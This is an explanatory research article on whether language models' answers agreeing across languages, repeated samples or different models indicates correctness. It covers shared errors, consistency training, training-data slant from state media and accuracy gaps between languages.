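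One question, written in Italian, was where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his degree. When the model reasoned in English, it answered the University of Buenos Aires, an obvious guess for an Argentine. When it chose to reason in Spanish, it correctly answered the National University of La Plata. Suppose the model answers La Plata in 3 of 13 languages, guesses Buenos Aires in 6, and names other universities in the remaining 4. Buenos Aires would win a vote by 6 to 3, although all 6 answers are guesses. They agree because the same university is the obvious guess in each language.

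Diskind and colleagues tried to correct for this by telling the model that the majority could be wrong and that some languages might be better informed about the subject. On ECLeKTic, this raised accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.0%, which is within the margin of error. Sending every question through the language of its original Wikipedia article worked better than sending it through English (51.0% compared with 47.6%), but nearly half the answers were still wrong. A dissenting answer in the local language deserves extra weight, but it isn't reliable enough to accept on its own.

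### How independent the languages are

A model's answers to the same question in two languages are only partly independent. In the formula for copying, the chance that the second answer repeats the first would have to vary with the fact and the pair of languages. It is probably high when the languages share a script, or when the fact is rare in one language and the model learned it from the other. It is probably lower when the scripts differ and each language has plenty of its own text on the subject.

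These conclusions are better supported for small models than for the best current ones. The studies of internal activity used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the newest models whose answers were compared, GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, date from 2025. Larger models may share more between languages. In Liu and colleagues' study of names, the share of facts that Gemma 3 recalled in both of two languages rose from 35% with 1 billion parameters to 64% with 12 billion. But Ai and colleagues found that greater size did little to improve consistency. Outside researchers can't examine the layers of a closed model, but they can repeat the comparison between 13 attempts in one language and one attempt in each of 13 languages. If both did equally well on a new model, asking in other languages would add little beyond extra attempts at the same question.

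## How often answers that agree are wrong

Researchers have measured how often matching answers are wrong when they come from one model asked repeatedly in the same language, from one model asked in two languages, and from two different models.

The error rate among matching answers means little unless it is compared with the model's overall error rate. If a model is wrong on 50% of all questions in a test and on 45% of the questions where its answers agree, a user learns very little from the agreement.

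### Agreement between samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models from the Qwen and Llama families on trivia and science questions. They took each model's answer at temperature zero, then drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

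Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, and sometimes slightly more. Asking a large model the same question again will therefore expose a smaller share of its mistakes. A repeated answer from a large model isn't necessarily less likely to be true, because larger models also get more questions right and may repeat more right answers.

One model always gave aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, although magnesium is lighter. Tan and colleagues found the same mistake on several blogs. Another error was confusing a full moon with a new moon, which suggests that a model can also repeat a mistake because it mixes up two related ideas. Such errors may well recur in other languages, since Piratla and colleagues found that a model's answers agree across languages more often on questions where it repeatedly gives the same answer.

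Tan and colleagues then tested methods for detecting errors. One method, semantic entropy, groups a model's answers by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of error. With inconsistent errors, it rated a right answer as more trustworthy than a wrong one 82–92% of the time. With self-consistent errors, it did so 36–54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had selected these errors because the answers never varied, so a method that relies on variation was bound to fail.

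A classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 75–86% on self-consistent errors, compared with 86–96% on inconsistent ones. Errors that the model repeats are harder to detect from its internal activity, but they can still be detected to some extent.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often repeated answers are wrong. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

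In 77% of GPQA cases, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so the error rate was only 4 percentage points lower when agreement was strong. These figures imply that the most common answer reached 80% agreement about 83% of the time when it was right and about 71% of the time when it was wrong.

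Agreement was a better guide to correctness on AIME, where two wrong answers are much less likely to match by chance than on GPQA. For GPT-4.1 mini, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.52–0.59 on AIME and 0.26–0.38 on GPQA. Working through the problem in steps also helped. On GPQA, 28% of the model's high-agreement answers were wrong when it did this, compared with 39% when it answered directly.

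The 48% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary factual questions. GPQA questions are very hard, and Ding notes that some seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same across all orders for only 56% of them.

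GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and has been superseded by newer models. Ding ran a smaller check on three newer Claude models, collecting ten answers from each model to each of 48 GPQA questions. When at least 80% of a model's answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus's answers reached that level of agreement most often, on 88% of the questions, but its most common answer was right on 58% of all 48 questions, compared with 63% for Sonnet.

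These numbers are rough, because Opus and Sonnet differed by only two or three right answers, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Still, the problem doesn't seem to be limited to GPT-4.1. Agreement can also be a useful sign of accuracy for one model and nearly useless for another. Sonnet's error rate fell from 37% overall to 20% when its answers agreed, while Opus's fell only from 42% to 36%.

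*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares ten frontier models by another kind of self-agreement. Each model produced outputs that applied a concept, then judged whether those outputs applied it correctly. Across 491 concepts, some models approved their own work much more consistently than others. The more consistent models also reproduced more mistakes from a set of physician-confirmed medical errors, even after the researchers adjusted for benchmark scores.

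One possible reason is that a model that misunderstands a concept will also approve its own misuse of it. But a comparison of ten models can't show much about causes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* also doesn't establish that, within one model, answers that pass the model's own check are worse than answers that fail it. The paper does give a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone.

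### Agreement between languages

*FIRMCORE* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models the profiles of two companies, once in Chinese and once in English translation. The models had to decide whether the companies had an opportunity to work together and, if so, how strong it was, what type of collaboration it involved and which company would provide the resources. An answer counted as right only if every part matched the human annotators' answer.

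Du and colleagues report how often each model gave the same answer in both languages and how often both answers were right. The difference is the rate of shared errors. For six of the models:

| Model | Right in Chinese | Same answer in both languages | Same wrong answer in both | Matching answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 61.6% | 77.3% | 21.5% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 57.6% | 79.6% | 25.0% | 31% |
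| Qwen3-2B | 52.0% | 75.1% | 25.4% | 34% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 41.5% | 61.7% | 26.1% | 42% |
| Gemma3-12B | 14.7% | 50.1% | 38.8% | 78% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.9% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 84% |

Across all 17 models, shared errors occurred in 6.3% to 38.8% of company pairs. The lowest rates came from weak models whose answers rarely matched. Agreement was still some evidence of correctness for every model. For Qwen3.6-27B, the most accurate model, agreement raised the chance of a right answer from 62% to 72%.

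Qwen3-2B shows how a model can be consistent without being good at the task. It is among the smallest models in the test, but its answers matched across languages almost as often as the best models' answers did. It usually answered that there was no opportunity, which was correct for about two-thirds of the pairs, and it found only 27% of the real opportunities in Chinese.

This task tests structured reasoning, not recall. The models were given the evidence, and because the English profiles were translations, any misleading detail appeared in both languages. The most common mistake was reporting an opportunity where two companies were merely in related businesses. At least one model made this mistake in Chinese on 1,836 pairs, and three or more models made it on 97% of those. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be reasonable judgements, since the first two human annotators gave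 the same complete answer for only 69% of pairs.

*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) reports a much lower figure, also for reasoning tasks. Of 11,401 pairs of matching answers in two languages, 225 (about 2%) were wrong. However, the count includes a shared error only if the model answered the question correctly in at least two other languages. It therefore leaves out questions the model gets wrong in nearly every language, where shared errors are probably most common.

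The closest direct measurement for factual recall comes from *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026), which tested two open models with 7 billion parameters on about 2,000 facts in 12 languages, with four possible answers to each question. OLMo 2, which was trained mainly on English, gave the same right answer in all 12 languages for 1.7% of the facts and the same wrong answer for 1.5%. About 53% of its unanimous answers were therefore right, compared with an average accuracy of 44% in a single language. For Qwen 2.5, a more multilingual model, the figures were 5.3% and 1.7%, so about 76% of its unanimous answers were right, compared with an average accuracy of 51% in a single language.

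If OLMo's answers had been independent across languages and its errors evenly spread, it would have given almost no unanimous answers, and more than 99.9% of those would have been right. Storage shared across languages could explain the difference, but so could questions that are easy or misleading in every language. The OLMo percentage comes from only about 65 unanimous answers, so the true share could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Both models are weak by current standards, and unanimity in 12 languages is much rarer than a match between two.

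Diskind and colleagues tested a stronger model on general facts, and their appendix gives the rate of agreement between pairs of languages. It doesn't separate right matches from wrong ones, but the published figures set limits on the share that were wrong. If average accuracy is a, the share of questions that a model gets right in both languages is 2a − 1 plus the share it gets wrong in both. Shared errors can't outnumber the questions it gets wrong in both. If the two answers agree on a share C of questions, the rate of shared errors can therefore be at most

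$$\frac{C - 2a + 1}{2}.$$

When the model answered directly, its accuracy was 54.6% and its answers agreed 49.8% of the time. This means that both answers were wrong in at most 41% of the matches, or 20.3% of all comparisons. When the model reasoned in 13 languages and took a vote before answering, accuracy rose to 72.3% and agreement to 74.1%, so at most 20% of the matches were wrong. At least 2% of the matches were wrong, because both answers could be right in at most 72.3% of comparisons. These limits are approximate because they assume that the judge made no mistakes and that the accuracy and agreement rates weight each language equally.

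Diskind and colleagues also had the model work through several languages within a single reply. After the first change of language, its answer stayed the same in 99% of cases. Separate conversations are therefore better for comparing languages, because later answers in the same reply will almost always repeat the earlier one.

### Agreement between models

Studies seem to disagree about how often separate models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. That average covers pairs drawn from 71 models. On a harder set, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42% for pairs drawn from 349 models, compared with 13% for random choices.

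Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. They took the errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated in every sample and checked how often five other models made the same errors just as consistently. The rate ranged from 5.4% to 14.2% on trivia questions and from 13.3% to 28.7% on science questions.

The two studies differ mainly in which questions they count. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* excludes every question that the second model gets right, while Tan and colleagues include them. Tan and colleagues also require the second model to repeat the error in every sample. Their models write their own answers, which allows more ways to be wrong than choosing from a few options.

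Both results could be true of the same two models. Suppose the first model repeats an error on 100 questions. The second model answers 50 of them correctly and repeats one wrong answer on 25 others, matching the first model's error on 15 of those 25. The models then agree on 60% of the questions where both repeat a wrong answer, but the second model repeats only 15% of the first model's errors.

Someone who uses a second model to check a wrong answer wants to know how often it will repeat that answer, out of all cases and not only those where it is also wrong. Tan and colleagues' measure is closer to this, but it is probably too low for a user who asks the second model only once. Their study doesn't count errors that the second model makes in only some samples, and these could still mislead the user.

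Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus on 46 hard questions from GPQA. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48–63% of the questions. It gave the same wrong answer as Haiku on 10 questions, Sonnet on 10 and Opus on 6, so when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model agreed, they were wrong about 21–45% of the time. All four models got 6 of the questions wrong, though errors in the answer key could explain some of these.

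Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open models whether claims were true. When two models both accepted a claim, it was false 8–37% of the time on three datasets that tested reading comprehension, logical inference and the tone of film reviews. For simple factual statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, it was false less than 3% of the time.

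They also worked out which features of a second model make it a good check. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each model accepts 30% of false claims and ρ is 0.25, there will be about 14% of false claims that both accept. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate but less similar one, with ρ at 0.15, lowers that share to 12%. Replacing it instead with a model that accepts only 15% of false claims lowers the share to about 9%, even if ρ stays at 0.25.

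The second model's accuracy can matter more than its origin. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using classifiers that labeled each claim true or false based on a model's internal activity. Mixing families made the errors less correlated but had little effect on the share of false claims that both models accepted, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

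Tan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they added a second model's internal activity to their detector, a model from a different family helped a little and a larger model helped more. On trivia questions, the detector for Qwen2.5-7B improved from 87% to 88% with a small Llama model and to 95% with a large one.

Asking models about both a claim and its opposite can expose some shared errors, even when the correct answer isn't known. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this test caught 30–78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. The test can't catch errors when models consistently accept the false claim and reject the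 true one.

### Whether a second model is a better check than a second language

None of these studies compares asking a second model with asking in a second language on the same questions. The indirect evidence favours a second model, provided it is at least as accurate as the first. In *FIRMCORE*, Qwen3.6-27B repeated about 56% of its Chinese errors in English, and Kimi-K2.7 repeated about 45%. The models in Tan and colleagues' study repeated at most 29% of another model's persistent errors. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is another reason to favour a second model: it has its own parameters, so it can correct a mistake that exists only in the first model's parameters.

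Asking in a second language may be the better check for a fact that appears mostly in that language. Another model asked in English may miss the fact for the same reason as the first, or make the same obvious guess, such as the University of Buenos Aires for the Argentine lawyer. A user could also combine the two checks by asking another company's model in the local language. But a misconception common across languages could still mislead both models.

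### Training a model to agree

Training a model to give the same answers in every language can make its answers agree without making them more accurate, so a high consistency score may no longer indicate good recall. Von Rad and colleagues compared four training methods on the *PolyFact* questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the right answer in each language separately. DCO, the method from *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, brings the probabilities of the model's answers in different languages closer together. CM-Align uses the model's English answers as a guide for the other languages. The researchers' own method rewards right answers and adds a bonus when the answers in all 12 languages are right.

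The table compares supervised fine-tuning with DCO. Its accuracy figures are averages over the 12 languages.

| Model and training | Average accuracy | Same right answer in all 12 languages | Same wrong answer in all 12 languages | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, before training | 44.4% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 53% |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuning | 48.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 62% |
| OLMo 2, DCO | 45.6% | 6.4% | 4.1% | 61% |
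| Qwen 2.5, before training | 51.2% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuning | 57.9% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5, DCO | 56.6% | 11.8% | 3.0% | 80% |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy most in both models, and DCO improved consistency most. In OLMo, fine-tuning added 4 points of accuracy while the share of unanimous answers fell slightly. DCO more than tripled the share of unanimous answers but added only about 1 point of accuracy.

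DCO also raised unanimous errors in OLMo from 1.5% to 4.1% of facts. But unanimous right answers increased by a larger factor, so on these questions, an answer that was the same in all 12 languages was slightly more likely to be right than before.

On a harder test of academic knowledge, Qwen's unanimous answers became less reliable after CM-Align training. The share that were right fell from 92% to 78%, because unanimous errors rose from 1.2% to 4.0% of questions while unanimous right answers barely changed, from 13.8% to 14.0%. Qwen's accuracy on the test also fell by 2 to 3 points. The researchers' own method rewarded only right answers, but it had a similar effect on OLMo, where the share fell from 79% to 62%. Both changes involve a few percent of the questions, so chance may account for part of them.

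Gains in consistency on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to ordinary use either. When the models answered without a list of options, DCO left Qwen's accuracy almost unchanged, while the researchers' own method raised it by 8 to 9 points. Von Rad and colleagues warn that such training could also spread a model's factual errors more consistently across languages.

A model's consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developer trained it. OLMo gave unanimous answers on 3.2% of facts before DCO and 10.5% after. This increase is not a sign of much better recall, because the model still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

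## What disagreement between languages shows

If a chatbot says in English that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and in Swahili that it opened in 1934, the user can tell that at least one answer is wrong without looking up the date. Matching answers wouldn't prove the date is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every language. Disagreement therefore seems more informative than agreement, but whether it is depends on how often a model's answers match.

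### How much a disagreement should lower confidence

In the formula for copying, r is an answer's chance of being right, m the number of possible wrong answers and c the chance of copying. Copied answers always match, so disagreements arise only when the answers are independent, and c drops out of the calculation. After a disagreement, the probability that a particular one of the two answers is right is

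$$\frac{r(1-r)}{1 - r^2 - (1-r)^2/m}.$$

The numerator is the probability that this answer is right and the other is wrong. The denominator is the probability that two independent answers differ. With nine possible wrong answers, the results are:

| Accuracy (r) | A given answer is right after a disagreement | Both answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 51% |
| 60% | 39% | 23% |
| 80% | 45% | 10% |
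| 95% | 49% | 2% |

A disagreement between languages lowers confidence most when the model is accurate. If a user was 95% sure of the first answer, a conflicting answer in another language should lower that confidence to about 50%, because when two accurate sources conflict, usually only one is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two answers is right, so each has a 50% chance whatever the value of r.

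A user about to ask a second time can't expect the reply to raise her confidence on average, because the rise after a match and the fall after a disagreement, each multiplied by its probability, cancel out. The rarer result therefore changes her confidence more. When r is 0.6 and there is no copying (c = 0), a match raises her confidence from 60% to 95%, while a disagreement lowers it to 39%. When c is 0.8, a match raises it only to 63%, but a disagreement still lowers it to 39%. Disagreement is more informative whenever answers match more than half the time, which here means when c is above about 0.2.

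Disagreement can also be used to estimate a model's minimum error rate without knowing the right answers. When two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, so if a model's answers differ between two languages on a share D of questions, its average error rate across the two is at least D/2. When Diskind and colleagues' model answered directly, its answers differed in 50.2% of comparisons, which implies an error rate of at least 25%, and the actual rate was 45%. Agreement doesn't set a maximum error rate in the same way, because matching answers can both be wrong.

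The 39% figure depends on the assumption that right and wrong answers are equally likely to carry over to the second language. If right answers carried over 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%, the first answer would be right in only 14% of disagreements, and the second in 54%.

Most models are also better in some languages than in others. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in English and 50% in Swahili, and the answers are independent. When the two answers disagree, the English one is right about 68% of the time, the Swahili one 17%, and neither is right 15% of the time. A user who has to choose should take the English answer, but with less confidence than before she saw the Swahili one. She also needs to know which language is stronger for her kind of question, which isn't always English.

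### How often models disagree

Aggarwal and colleagues asked 14 open models which country a city, politician, festival or other subject belongs to. The test had about 800 questions, each in 13 languages, which the researchers describe as 10,000 facts. The best model, Llama-3-70B, was wrong 2.4% of the time when the question was in the language of the country concerned and 9.9% of the time in other languages. For the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 34.7% and 66.0%.

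The test probably exaggerates how many facts the models can recall in one language but not in another. When a question is in the country's own language, the right answer is always the country that the researchers paired with that language. A model with no information about Rashed Al Shashai could still answer Saudi Arabia because the question was in Arabic. If the question were in Swahili, the same approach would produce Kenya, and the test would count the mismatch as a fact lost between languages.

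*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) avoided this problem by using questions on many local topics. Native speakers of 31 languages wrote 500 questions per language, based on popular Wikipedia pages in that language. Of the questions that a model got right in either the local language or English, even the best models got only 46% right in both. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered about 34% of questions correctly in the local language and 28% in English. If answering a question correctly in one language had made it no more likely to do so in the other, the overlap would have been about 18%, so either the model could recall many of the same facts in both languages or the same questions were easy in both.

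An answer counted as right only if it matched a listed answer word for word. This probably lowered the overlap, since some chat models ignored the required format, especially in English. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025.

Ahmad and colleagues reported a smaller figure for an easier task, fact-checking, in September 2026. Eight open models judged the truth of 1,500 claims in eight languages. Of the claims a model judged correctly in English, it misjudged an average of 15.7% in another language. The rate ranged from 9.7% for Qwen-32B to 28.5% for Mistral-7B. Random sampling of answers can't explain the disagreement between languages, because the researchers directly compared each model's scores for "true" and "false". These rates leave out claims that a model judged correctly only in the other language, so the total rate of disagreement was higher.

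Newer models do better, though partly because they recall more facts in every language. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy in other languages rose almost linearly with accuracy in the source language. To measure transfer separately, the researchers asked each question ten times per language and estimated what fraction of a model's success in the source language carried over to the others.

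On ECLeKTic, the test based on single-language Wikipedia articles, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b both scored about 0.82. The larger model correctly answered 25.4% of questions in other languages, and the smaller one 18.0%. The larger model recalled more facts, but the proportion of them it failed to recall in another language was about the same. Bajpai and colleagues consider transfer between languages nearly solved on their two other tests, which cover mathematics and academic subjects, but not on ECLeKTic.

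The largest recent comparison is from November 2026. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, and translated them into English. They separated facts found mainly in local sources, such as those about folk practices and vernacular cooking, from questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as those on physics. Accuracy on the two kinds was:

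| Model | Local facts, original language | Local facts, English | Same answer everywhere, original language | Same answer everywhere, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.2% | 63.3% | 81.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 63.4% | 78.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 60.8% | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.3% | 45.6% | 56.7% | 66.8% |

Gemini's accuracy on local facts was 12 points lower in English than in the original language, so it must have got at least 12% of them right in the original language and wrong in English. Some of the drop may come from the translations, which GPT-5.5 produced. Gemini also lost almost 6 points on questions where local knowledge shouldn't matter, such as those about physics. After subtracting each model's loss on those questions, the three commercial models in the table still did 5 to 6 points better on local facts in the original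 language. Most of the open models did better in English, so which language to trust when the answers disagree depends on the model as well as the subject.

### When the right answer is the same in every language

Disagreement between languages is easiest to interpret when the fact doesn't depend on who is asking. For example, a polling deadline in Ohio is the same whether a voter asks in Spanish or English.

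de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six chatbots on questions of this kind for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. For each of ten US states, they asked 15 questions about voting in both languages, with web search turned on. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%. GPT-5.5 fell least, from 89% to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%.

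Most of the difference came from omissions. In Spanish, the chatbots more often gave the correct main point but left out a deadline, an exception or a list of accepted documents. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, they gave complete answers 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. An incomplete answer in Spanish need not contradict a complete one in English, so a check that looks only for contradictions would miss many of these failures, even though a missing detail could lead a voter to lose her vote.

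This mainly tested lookup, but some answers cited no sources, probably because the chatbot had not searched. Only a third of these answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. Recall may therefore have been weaker in Spanish too, although the chatbots may have skipped searching on particular kinds of question.

The researchers asked each question only once, so a difference on a single question could be chance, but a 16-point gap over 900 answers in each language is too large for that. They also chose states with recent changes or disputes, which probably made the test harder than average. On four questions, at least 7 of the 12 answers (six chatbots in two languages) were outdated or inaccurate, so at least one chatbot must have been wrong in both languages on each of those questions. A voter who compared that chatbot's two answers might have found that they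 agreed on a rule the state had already changed.

When a model answers from memory, a disagreement between languages may mean that it has learned the fact but can't produce it in one of them. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but in Hindi it confused the name with "De Janeiro" and placed the city in Brazil.

Ahmad and colleagues found more general evidence of failed recall. Llama-3B scored a true Arabic claim above a false one only 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity did so 87% of the time. Across all eight models, slightly under half of the gap between English and other languages came from the models failing to use information they contained. The rest came from weaker internal information about the claims.

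The researchers then adjusted the models' internal activity in other languages to resemble the pattern for English. This closed 75% of the average gap, but the share of correct English judgements that the models got wrong in another language fell only from 15.7% to 12.3%. A model can be almost equally accurate in two languages and still judge different claims correctly in each, so equal scores don't show that the disagreements have gone.

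### When the source texts differ

A model can also give conflicting answers in different languages because the texts it learned from conflict, even when it recalls what it learned in each language perfectly well. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and English, then translated each pair of answers into the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, chose the one more favourable to China's government. They picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time.

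To find out why, the researchers searched a large public collection of Chinese training text for passages that matched articles the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned some political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The effect was weaker in languages that share less of their writing system with Chinese.

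The experiment shows that such text can shift a model's answers, but outsiders can't see how much of it commercial developers use. GPT-3.5 is also old, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports an audit of the newer GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries. Answers favoured those in power more often in the languages of countries with less open media.

A more favourable answer can still be true, and English sources have slants of their own. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) counted false claims instead in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, an audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Ten leading chatbots produced more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. In Russian and Chinese, over half the replies contained a false claim or failed to answer.

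Asking a model the same question several times in each language can help distinguish failed recall from conflicting sources. Varying answers in one language suggest failed recall, while consistent answers that differ between languages suggest that the model learned different accounts. This test can mislead, because a model that can't recall a fact may make the same obvious guess every time. Reading the sources in both languages is a better test when they are available.

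Making a model give the same answer in every language can be harmful when its sources conflict. A developer could make the Chinese and English answers match by translating every question into English first. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove only a visible symptom of the influence on the training text. Users would no longer see that the accounts differ, and they would still not know which one the model had adopted.

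### When more than one answer is right

Some questions, like which number to call for an ambulance, have different right answers in different places. *INCLUDE-2.0* gives speed limits, voting ages and professional licences as examples, and *Location Not Found* (2026) adds the minimum wage. A model that gives the same answer to such a question in every language may be defaulting to one country, perhaps the United States.

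The language of a question is only a rough clue to which country the user is asking about. Spanish, Arabic and French are each spoken in many countries with different laws, and the Spanish speakers in the election test were asking about American states. A good assistant states which country it is assuming or asks which one the user means. Users can also name the country in the question. If both questions specify Mexico, for example, and the answers in two languages still differ, one of them is probably wrong.

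Naming the country in a question may also make models more accurate when people ask in English. On questions whose answers vary by region, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 77.7% in the original language and 69.7% in English translation. Romanou and colleagues don't test why, but a translated exam question about the voting age may no longer show which country's law it is about.

Other questions depend on custom or judgement. *XLQA* (2025), a multilingual test, counts questions about the "most famous tower" and the "national dish" among those whose expected answer can vary with region or culture. Someone who asks in Korean may have a different tower in mind from someone who asks in Arabic. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) classifies a disagreement as cultural if both statements can be valid in some region, society or tradition, and as a contradiction if they can't both be true in any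 context.

This test doesn't settle disputed matters of fact. Two national curricula may give incompatible accounts of who started a war, and each may be the accepted answer in its own country's exams. A model that gives each reader her own country's version may keep her from learning about the dispute, while one that gives everyone the same version may present one side's view as settled. It would be better to describe the dispute and the evidence for each side in every language. That would also be a uniform answer, so the problem is leaving out the disagreement, not uniformity itself.

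Tests of consistency therefore need to separate these questions from those with one answer, but the sorting is uncertain. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 on 76% of the labels they checked in *INCLUDE-2.0*, which has four categories of question.

### Choosing between available answers

When a question has several valid answers, a model may be able to give any of them but tend to give different ones in different languages. Many people have more than one occupation, for example, while most countries have one capital. Manev found that answers differed most between languages on questions about people's occupations and cities of origin, and least on capitals. On a scale from 0 (identical patterns of answers) to 1 (no overlap), the average distance between languages was 0.41 for occupations and 0.13 for capitals.

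In experiments published in July 2026, Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The simplest method was to tell the model to take the perspective of someone from the matching population. On one version of the test, the distance between its English answers and its answers in the target language fell from 0.52 to 0.40 for German and from 0.58 to 0.49 for Bulgarian. The drop for Spanish, from 0.47 to 0.41, could have been due to chance.

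The instruction contained none of the answers, so the model must already have been able to produce them in English. Manev concludes that inconsistency is "at least partly a selection problem". The qualification is needed because most of the distance between the answers remained. Many of the facts also had several valid answers, and the experiment measured whether the answers moved towards those in another language, not whether they were correct. It therefore provides little evidence of how often a model that can produce the right date in English selects a wrong one in German.

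Manev also gave the model a choice between an answer typical of the target culture and one typical of English-speaking countries. The instruction raised the share of target-culture choices from 33% to 86%. The prompt supplied both options, so the model may simply have picked the one that fitted the stereotype.

Changing the model's internal activity more directly could do damage. In one setting, an adjustment meant to produce Bulgarian-style answers made results worse for 182 ordinary factual subjects and better for 36. A developer who reduces disagreement this way would have to check that the model still gets other facts right.

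### Trusting a model in one language but not another

If trust should follow accuracy, a model can deserve trust in one language and not in another. In Ahmad and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-67B scored a true claim above a false one 88% of the time in English, 87% in German and 64% in Arabic. An Arabic speaker could infer very little about the model's accuracy in Arabic from an English speaker's good experience with it.

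Switching to English only sometimes helps people who speak less represented languages. In Hupkes and Bogoychev's test, the Bengali questions were among the hardest in the set when the models answered in Bengali and among the easiest in English translation. But the newer commercial models in *INCLUDE-2.0* did better, on average, on local facts in the original languages. Romanou and colleagues also found that models missed some regional facts in both languages, mostly about particular countries, so switching wouldn't help with those.

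Someone who reads only one language never sees the disagreement, so she gets the wrong answer without a warning. A system could compare the answers for her. If the model that is right 80% of the time in English and 50% in Swahili answered a Swahili speaker's questions in both languages, its answers would match on 41% of questions, and 97% of those would be right if the answers were independent. On the other 59%, the system could give the English answer in Swahili and warn her that it has about a two in three chance of being correct.

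Aggarwal and colleagues propose something similar, which they call calibrated multilingualism. A model would recognise where each of its languages is reliable and draw on the best one for the question. Developers would need accuracy records by language and subject to build or test such a system. *INCLUDE-2.0* has questions in 91 languages, while current models are trained on text in more than 1,000.
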